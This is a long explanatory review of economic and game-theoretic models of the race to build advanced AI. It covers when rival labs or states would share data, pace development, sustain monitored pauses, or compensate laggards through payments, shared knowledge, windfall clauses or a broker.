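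If two firms share their data, both have lower costs, but each faces a stronger competitor. When they must share everything or nothing, the firm with less data gains from sharing, while the firm with more data gains only if its rival contributes enough. Suppose *β* is 1 and the products' similarity is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The firm with more data then agrees only if its rival has more than a third of their combined data. This threshold rises to 41% as the products become nearly identical. It is higher still if the firms compete by setting prices instead of output, and lower if the learning task is harder.

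If the firms can share part of their data and settle the amounts by Nash bargaining, the smaller firm shares all of its data. With the same numbers, and if machine learning has only a small effect on costs, the larger firm shares about 27% of its data with a rival half its size and about 0.2% with a rival a tenth of its size.

Tsoy and Konstantinov added a coalition stage for markets with three or more firms. The firm with the most data proposes coalitions first, and a coalition forms only if every invited firm accepts. Its members then leave the talks, and the remaining firm with the most data proposes next. They solved this game in 10,000 simulated markets for each setting by working backwards from the last possible offer. The average coalition was smaller when the products were more similar or the learning task was easier.

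They also consider two kinds of treaty. A treaty that requires every firm to join depends on the largest firm, which has the most to lose. If joining is optional and members share data only with each other, the members are always the smallest firms, up to some cut-off. For example, suppose three firms have 10, 3 and 2 million records, *β* is 1 and their products are quite similar, at 0.8 on the scale. The two smaller firms pool their data. The largest earns less than before, but it would earn even less if it joined. Eyckmans and colleagues note that most models predict full membership when a coalition hurts outsiders, but this example shows that the prediction can fail when firms are unequal.

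The model suggests that labs with similar amounts of data are the most likely partners, and that labs with similar products will be reluctant to share. Labs would probably be more willing to share information about dangerous failures, because it improves a rival's product less than training data does. But Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that all the firms' data are of the same kind, that training costs are negligible and that the law doesn't prevent sharing, and none of these is a safe assumption for frontier labs.

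A contract can make the larger firm less reluctant to share data by limiting what its rivals receive. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that compete on model accuracy instead of price. Under the paper's preferred contract, the firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and each of the others receives just enough to improve its accuracy by the same percentage. If the largest firm's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, a firm that started at 70% gets enough data to reach 77%. All the firms' profits rise by the same proportion, and none takes customers from another member.

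No firm can gain by understating how much data it has. In tests on data from a hotel recommendation system, sharing helped most when the learning task was hard or the firms started with similar amounts of data, which fits the earlier model. But the firms must send copies of their data to a central body they all trust, and rival AI labs may find that harder to accept than the division of the gains.

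## Agreements between AI developers that no one enforces

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of a race to build advanced AI, in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first. Each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, but real labs can watch one another and change course. They might therefore sustain a mutual slowdown without a court to enforce it, because each would expect the others to speed up if it did. Recent models differ on when this would work.

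### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released in September 2026, models two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises the highest safe level of capability at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the safe level. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their future profits, and the risk can grow as the more advanced firm moves further above it. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay above the safe level until safety research catches up.

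Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

*exp(αA − βB)*, where *α* is greater than *β* and both are positive.

A firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

Suppose *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.2, *β* is 0.1 and time runs in years. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both stay level with the safety threshold, which is what pacing means here, profits grow by about 5% a year and nobody is in danger. Pacing costs each firm 5 percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile only if racing would bring a risk of disaster of at least 5% a year. In general, this lower cutoff is

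*(1 − g)(α − β)* = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The firms compare the cutoff with the effective hazard. A hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes, given that it hasn't struck yet. During a race it may rise, so the effective hazard reduces its whole path to one number. It is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold exactly as valuable to the firms as the actual race. If *R* is the value of racing forever, as a multiple of current annual profit, and *r* is the discount rate, then

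*effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)*.

With a discount rate of 15% and an effective hazard of 0.07, racing is worth 8.3 times current annual profit. Pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit, or 1/(0.15 − 0.05), so both firms prefer pacing.

There is also an upper cutoff, *(1 − g)α*, which is 0.10 here. If the hazard is above it, a firm with a small lead benefits from slowing to the pace of safety research, even though its rival will race regardless. The leader gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year but avoids the danger until the rival catches up.

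| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| From 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.10 | Only pacing |

An unenforced agreement matters most in the middle region. There, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race permanently if either firm stops pacing. Unlike the earlier threat of a price war, this threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

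Firms also have to reach the agreement early enough. If the hazard is 0.07 everywhere above the threshold, two equal firms that have already passed it will pause only if safety research needs less than about 1.7 years to catch up. If it needs longer, the lost growth and the danger from existing models make racing the better choice. Firms that keep racing while they negotiate could lose the chance of an agreement. Faster safety research would help: raising *g* to 0.75 halves both cutoffs and moves a constant hazard of 0.07 into the region where only pacing lasts.

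### Hidden progress

Labs often use a model internally before the public sees it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the new capability is invisible to the rival, earns no profit and creates no danger. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of *(1 − g)* times the lag. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are then moving at top speed.

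The table applies the paper's formula to the earlier numbers, with a discount rate of 15% and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 0.051 | 0.2 years |
| 0.055 | 1.0 years |
| 0.06 | 2.1 years |
| 0.07 | 4.7 years |

At hazards below 0.05, pacing fails however short the lag, and from 0.10 upwards it can survive any lag. In between, the more firms fear a disaster, the more secrecy an agreement can survive. These lags are long compared with the months for which a lab might hold back a model, but the example assumes slow growth. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the longest lag that pacing could survive at the second hazard in the table would be about five weeks.

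A lab can shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow its internal work. The case for doing so is probably stronger than the model implies, because an AI system that a lab uses only internally could still cause a disaster or speed up the lab's research.

More visibility doesn't always help. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why such a pause is hard to arrange when stopping is permanent. In its model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so the danger ends when both firms stop.

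If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, they don't need an agreement to avoid an endless race, which would make disaster certain. Eventually a further advance would add more danger than profit even if the rival stood still. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and want to stop as well. If detection is very slow, the rival would keep going for too long after one firm stopped, so endless racing becomes one of the possible equilibria.

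Suppose each firm also suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, they race until disaster strikes. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and slightly faster detection can rule out immediate stopping, because a firm then loses less by waiting and prefers to see the other stop first. Much faster detection makes immediate stopping possible again.

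Partial monitoring could therefore be worse than none, though this result depends on labs being unable to restart once they stop. A lab that could restart would risk less by stopping first. In the September model, where labs can restart, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder.

### Several labs competing for a prize

Both models have only two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models two or more labs, with three in the main case, during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them would have earned. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins it 55% of the time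 instead of a third of the time.

Gan explains the race by comparing how much safety a month's delay must buy. If the industry chose one pace for everybody, it would accept another month whenever that reduced the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up) by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. For a lab choosing alone, the requirement is

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs this comes to 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 points. The 0.75 is three times the industry's figure because a lab's speed endangers all three labs' earnings and it counts only its own. The 7.5 comes from the prize. A month's head start takes winning chances from rivals, so it is valuable to the lab but adds nothing for the industry.

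| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

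The figures for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and chose *κ* so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. The comparisons between rows are more informative than the levels, but they depend on the same assumptions. The prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the two causes of the race could be removed. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25%, the prize explains 44%, and labs ignoring the harm they do to one another explains more.

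In this table, adding labs makes each one race harder because it has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the total loss. The table assumes that the industry's danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may devote less to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one to five labs.

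Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed. They and Gan make different assumptions about what an extra firm brings with it, so their agreement is some evidence that fragmentation is dangerous.

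One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Making every lab use more of its computing power for safety also has a limited effect. When the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%.

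Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs in this model choose their research share once for the whole period, so none can punish a rival for breaking the pledge. The result is therefore consistent with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where pacing lasts because of the prospect of punishment.

In Gan's model, the race would slow without any pledge if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added, so the labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, which would restore part of the reward for speed. Foreign rivals could also read what they published.

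### A pause with a clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

During the pause, both countries stop capability research but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and closes the gap faster. A programme that starts when the pause begins takes 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months for one that starts a year later and 5.7 months for one that starts two years later. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect cheating and restart its own programme.

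Gan then calculates whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. The payoffs are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

If monitoring catches a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. A country therefore gets 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1 if it is caught in time. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32%. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from the pause. At the assumed cost, spending 1.5 gives a 32% chance of detecting cheating within 6.89 months. The pause can last only until month 18.9, because after that catching up takes less than 6.89 months.

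The pause would last longer, until month 25.5, if the countries also committed to equal safety research and verified it, because a safer pause is more valuable and cheating is less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36 months would remain for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart.

All three dates depend on assumed numbers, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence for how much the countries value survival and control. Small changes to the assumptions move the first date a long way. It falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if computing power doubles every three months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. They also never agree if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then close a six-month gap in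 4.4 months. Rival labs are probably closer to that case than to Gan's main example.

The model also treats overtaking a paused leader as decisive, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months still finishes the takeoff period first. So a temporary lead would have to be very valuable in itself to justify the payoff of 3.2.

Greater danger can undermine this pause. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, whereas Gan's simulation of the takeoff period gives 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. A race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can then last only until month 10.4. In the September model by Fudenberg and Koh, greater danger favours pacing because a firm that has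 sped up can slow down again when racing is no longer worthwhile, whereas a country that cheats in Gan's model has committed to finishing.

### Two governments with one choice each

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, use a simpler model. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most work. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a careful country facing an accelerating one wins with a lower probability *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, if

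*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 4 and *x* is 0.3, so the left side is 1.2. If the cost is 1, two careful countries expect 7 each, but either could get 7.2 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and get 6 each. If the cost is 2, a country that accelerates alone gets only 6.2, so two careful countries have no reason to change. Both accelerating is also still an equilibrium, which makes this a coordination game.

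Even when the cost is 1, countries can still cooperate if they face the choice repeatedly. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, profits before its arrival don't matter, and any cheating leads both countries to accelerate from the next round on. A country that cheats expects a payoff of 0.1 × 7.2 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.12, which is less than the 7 it would get by staying careful. If the chance of arrival is 90%, its expected payoff from cheating is 7.08, so the agreement fails. A round can't be shorter than the time it takes to notice cheating and respond, so slow detection matters more as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues also stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

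Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state might stop developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, purely out of self-interest. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. They measure the cost of catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

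| Assumptions | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30%, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the thresholds, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. More uncertainty also makes it easier, because racing then improves a state's chances of winning by less.

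When states are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both paused, the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and a catastrophe causes a loss of 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races because that is its best chance of winning.

In the model, a state gives up less by pausing than it would in a real moratorium. A state that pauses can still win, and two equal states that both pause each win half the time, so pausing is closer to careful development than to stopping. Roussel and colleagues also cite opinion polls and government statements as evidence that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. That fear may be growing, but the evidence doesn't show whether any state rates the harm of losing control above these thresholds.

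### Where the disagreements come from

The models make different assumptions about whether holding back does any good while a rival races.

| Model | Parties | What one party's restraint achieves | Can the others respond to cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two firms | Safety until the rival catches up, if the leader slows | Yes, once they see it |
| Gan on labs | Three labs in the main case | 27% of the common rule's benefit | No |
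| Gan on countries | Two countries | Half the risk of a mutual race | Yes, if they detect it in time |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | Nothing | Only in the repeated version |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | A chance of winning safely | No |

In the RAND model, one racing country is enough to create the full danger, so a country that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Both countries may therefore still race, however great the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that holds back might still win and prevent a catastrophe, so if the harm from a catastrophe is great enough, both countries pause even if they don't trust each other.

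How much the developers themselves would lose matters just as much. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* count only their own lost profits. If disasters would strike at a rate of 0.12 a year but only a third of them would end the firms' profits, the hazard to those profits is 0.04. That is below the cutoff of 0.05, so the firms race even though the danger to everyone is three times as high. A government might also count harm to its population, so a result about self-interested states can't be assumed to hold for companies. Legal liability could narrow the difference by making companies pay for more of the harm.

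Restraint is harder to sustain when winning is worth more. In Gan's model of labs, removing the reward for speed reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. The September model by Fudenberg and Koh has no final prize, only profits that rise gradually with a firm's lead, so the rival always has time to retaliate. If one breakthrough would settle the competition for good, a lab could cheat and win before anyone responded, and pacing would be harder to sustain than that model suggests.

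The two-firm results also look optimistic for an industry with several leading labs. If two labs hold back while a third keeps racing, the danger continues, and each lab may prefer to be the one outside the agreement, as in the five-lab example, where the stable coalitions were small. With more than two labs, a threat to race forever is also poorly targeted, because it hurts the labs that kept the agreement as much as the one that broke it.

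None of these models includes bargaining over shares. The firms in both papers by Fudenberg and Koh have identical profit functions and can't pay each other. Gan's labs can't trade a slower pace for money or access. The governments in the RAND model and in the one by Roussel and colleagues only choose whether to race. Gan's model of a pause comes closest, because the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses, but each country's share of control after a contested race is fixed in advance.

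The division of control between the leader and the follower strongly affects how long the pause can last. If the leader would get 55% of control instead of half, the last date on which the pause is sustainable falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it falls to month 2.9. The follower then has less to gain from the pause, so it is more tempted to cheat. The leader gains more, but in the model it cannot transfer any of that gain to the follower.

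## Compensating the members who gain less

A leader that gains from a slowdown can offer part of its gain to a laggard that loses from it. Suppose that if two labs race, the leader expects a payoff of 6 and the laggard 5. A joint slowdown would make both safer but also preserve the leader's advantage, so the leader would get 10 and the laggard only 3.

| | Leader | Laggard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
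| Both race | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Joint slowdown without payment | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Joint slowdown with a payment of 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The total rises from 11 to 13, but the laggard loses 2 and will refuse unless the leader pays it at least 2. The leader gains 4, so it will pay up to 4. A payment of 3 would split the gain equally, leaving each better off by 1.

The laggard can demand a larger payment if it becomes a greater threat to the leader before the talks. If it builds a larger computing cluster that reduces the leader's payoff from a race to 4 and leaves its own at 5, the payment that gives both equal gains rises from 3 to 4. New labs might enter the race in the hope of similar payments.

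The labs may also disagree about what racing is worth. If the laggard is optimistic about its chances and values a race at 7.5, it will ask for at least 4.5, which is more than the leader will pay. Neither lab can prove the other wrong, because the value of racing depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

The leader might not pay what it promises. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) defines payments as self-enforcing if nobody can gain by changing its conduct while they continue and no payer can gain by withdrawing them. The second condition limits a payment to the harm that the recipients could do to the payer by changing their own conduct. The laggard will also discount a promise it doubts. A promised 3 persuades it only if it thinks the chance of payment is at least two-thirds, and a promised 4 only if it thinks the chance is at least one-half. A court could enforce a contract,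 but paying a rival to compete less risks violating antitrust law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that consumers have already sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### Why payments fail among identical labs

The leader can pay because it gains more than the laggard loses. A coalition of identical labs has no such member. In the earlier example of five labs, a coalition of three was stable, but each member of a coalition of four got 1.5 and could get 3 by leaving. Keeping all four would take a total payoff of 12, and they have only 6 between them. The lab outside the coalition can't make up the difference, because the fourth member's restraint is worth only 1 to it.

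Payments can work if some labs first give up the option of leaving. Suppose three labs bind themselves to hold back regardless of what the others do. Each of the other two would lose 1.5 by joining, so the three pay each of them 1.5. With all five labs holding back, the three that bound themselves get 1.5 each, up from 0.5, and the two recruits get 4 each. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) also concluded that countries in a coalition can finance its expansion out of their own gains, but only with some form of commitment.

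This moves the problem to an earlier stage, since every lab would rather be a recruit with 4 than a founder with 1.5. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) criticises models of environmental treaties for ignoring this kind of free-riding among those who are supposed to pay. Carraro also later became less hopeful, and in *Beyond Kyoto* considers it unlikely that every country would sign an agreement, even with transfers.

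### Paying with knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that compensates a laggard with knowledge instead of money. Two states research AI, and any discovery might be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, but it keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the agreement, they go back to racing.

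The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and accidents become rarer because only one state is trying out new technology.

Compensating the laggard with money can fail because the leader may later have no need to keep paying. Suppose the leader in the first example pays 3 a year and keeps advancing slowly while the laggard makes no progress. After a few years, a race might give the leader 9 and the laggard 2. The laggard would then accept the slowdown's 3 without any payment, so the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it falls so far behind. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying sooner. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, back to the first, so the deal fails. A lump sum also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.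 Sharing knowledge avoids these problems because it keeps the gap, and the laggard's ability to return to the race, unchanged.

Stafford and Trager do find cases in which paying money sustains an agreement, including some in which sharing knowledge doesn't. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. In that case, the gap would widen fast under a cash deal, and the laggard could predict fairly well when the payments would end.

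The size of the gap also matters. In one worked case, a discovery earns the leader 0.9 per period if only the leader has it, and earns each state 0.45 if both have it. A period of research costs 1, causes each state an average of 0.25 in accident damage, and produces a discovery 40% of the time. At the discount rate used, an income of 0.45 per period is worth 8.55 today. A period of research therefore brings the laggard an average of 3.42 for a cost of 1.25, so the laggard will continue even with no hope of winning, unless the leader offers it something in return for stopping.

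| Laggard's distance behind | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Prefers to race | Would share |
| Two discoveries | Would stop | Would share |
| Three or more | Would stop | Prefers to race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader three ahead will probably win anyway, so it prefers to keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It depends on high stakes. If losing lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear and won't share its discoveries, whatever the gap. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap always prevents a race, because a laggard far enough behind either accepts a deal or drops out without one.

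Real labs can't count how many discoveries separate them, so the table's gap of two shouldn't be taken literally. The reasoning still suggests that a leader will offer the most useful knowledge to rivals close enough to threaten its lead, and little to those far behind.

An agreement can work without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can research in secret until an accident exposes it. The agreement can still survive if the breakthrough is distant or accidents are likely, because secret research then isn't worthwhile. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one item at a time on a fixed schedule. This works in some cases, but if the leader makes no discoveries for a while, it may run out of things to share. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so bad luck can end the deal.

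### Strengthening a rival

A laggard that has the leader's knowledge will be a stronger rival if the agreement collapses. Stafford and Trager test their idea against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has the same problem. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several of them could probably have built a bomb within a decade. The final text of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear technology.

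Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager think the bargain helped, but alliances and security guarantees also discouraged countries from building weapons. They cite evidence that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. However, one of those studies also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. A similar trade in AI could be riskier, because the knowledge needed to build a useful model and a dangerous one may overlap more than the knowledge needed to build a power station and a bomb.

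A leader can reduce the risk by sharing only what makes its rival safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The United States did this to protect itself. Such help is poor compensation, however, because a laggard that expects to receive it anyway has no reason to give up anything in return.

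Governments could offer a lagging state other benefits, such as money, monitored access to the best models or a say in how the leader uses them. A benefit will change the laggard's decision only if it is worth more to the laggard than its chance of winning the race, and if the laggard expects to keep it. The leader can stop providing access through a programming interface at any time, just as it can stop a yearly payment. The laggard could keep a copy of the model itself, but giving it one would strengthen a competitor.

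### A share of the winner's profits

Labs that disagree about how much winning would be worth could promise a share of the profits instead of a fixed sum. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers commit to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. The losing labs would receive nothing directly, but they may prefer that the winner donate those profits rather than keep them.

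Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause in 2021 to the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding disaster. A firm's enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's victory would be for it compared with a disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the rival's victory is half as bad. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of

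*Δ/e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where *Δ* is its lead, measured so that a firm gives up 1 unit of capability to be completely safe.

A windfall clause makes losing less painful. If the winner donates a share *τ* of its profits, and the firms regard those donations as *d* times as bad as a disaster, the enmity falls to

*e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)*.

Suppose *e* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.3, so a donated dollar is worth 70 cents to the firms. Their formulas then give these results, with payoffs measured so that a safe victory without a clause is worth 1:

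| Leader's advantage | Chance of avoiding disaster without a clause | Smallest pledge that removes the danger | Leader's payoff without and with the clause | Rival's payoff without and with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 85% | 0.20, 0.74 | 0.10, 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 68% | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 26% | 0.80, 0.92 | 0.40, 0.55 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | None needed | 1, no gain | 0.50, no need |

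In a close race, the leader can give away most of its profits and still be better off, because it is much more likely to survive to earn them. A leader that is already far enough ahead to be safe would only lose by signing.

Firms could also sign before they know who will lead. In Bova and colleagues' two-firm base case, both firms gain from pledging the entire windfall if *d* is at most 0.4. This limit rises with more competitors or more enmity, so firms should be more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous.

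These results depend heavily on *d*. A company that cares only about its own profits doesn't value donations at all, so its *d* is 1. The clause would then cost the company money without making anyone safer, because its incentive to win would stay the same relative to the value of winning. A *d* of 0.4 means a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the company, and few shareholders are likely to value donations that highly.

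Firms can also stay out of an agreement and free-ride on their rivals' pledges. Bova and colleagues avoid this with a minimum-participation rule that requires every competitor to sign. But under that rule a single refusal, perhaps from a leader that already feels safe, releases all the others from their pledges.

The winner may also break its promise. Bova and colleagues show that firms which learn their positions during the race would usually still prefer the clause to having none, although the leader might want a smaller pledge. This result doesn't cover what happens after the race, when the clause has already had its effect on safety. A winner with a lead of 0.2 can then raise its payoff from 0.80 to 1 by keeping the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with that much wealth might also be able to obstruct the courts.

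### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI committed itself to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

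If a leader believed such a promise, it could slow down without worrying that the laggard would overtake it. But the promise includes no payment to the laggard, which in the first example loses 2 by giving up the race. OpenAI wrote in the charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI, so someone else's safe success could itself be the compensation. That might satisfy an organisation devoted to the mission, but investors who expect a return would probably want more.

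OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the promise applied. It could decide that a rival wasn't careful enough about safety, or that the rival's chance of success was 45%. AGI is hard to use as a trigger even in a contract between partners. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, but the companies removed that condition in April 2026, according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). The same article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying in September that he personally thought AGI had arrived. If he is right about OpenAI's own models, no rival can still come close to AGI before OpenAI does, so there are few cases left in which the promise could apply.

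OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but its more recent statements put less emphasis on standing aside, so a rival would be unwise to plan on its help. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), lists five principles and leaves out the promise. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards but also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

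### A broker for deals between labs

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a broker that labs could choose to use to share computing power, data and designs. The broker would charge a fee for each deal and spend it on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kapelko argues that labs rarely make such deals directly because finding compatible assets, settling rights and checking compliance cost too much. Labs would use the broker if its fee was lower than both those costs and the gain from the deal.

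Cooperation of this kind speeds up AI development, so Kapelko sets the fee, a Pigouvian tax, equal to the extra damage each deal is expected to cause. Suppose two labs are worth $200 billion together and a deal adds 10%, or $20 billion. The deal also brings the launch of a dangerous system forward by 0.2 years, and each year of safety research before launch makes disaster 10 percentage points less likely. The deal therefore raises the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, the fee is $10 billion and each lab keeps a gain of $5 billion.

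If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee takes the whole $20 billion and the labs have no reason to make the deal. A more productive deal wouldn't help, because in Kapelko's formula the fee rises in proportion to the gain. Kapelko assumes that large labs would gain far more than any reasonable fee, but this becomes less likely as the danger grows. There is no accepted way to estimate the cost of a disaster or how much a deal would hasten it, and the labs would have an incentive to argue for low figures.

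Two labs that met through the broker could make their next deal without it. In the example, each would save $5 billion in fees but lose access to later deals through the broker. The prospect of losing that access deters the labs if they expect many more deals, but it deters them less as the race nears its end, when their choices matter most.

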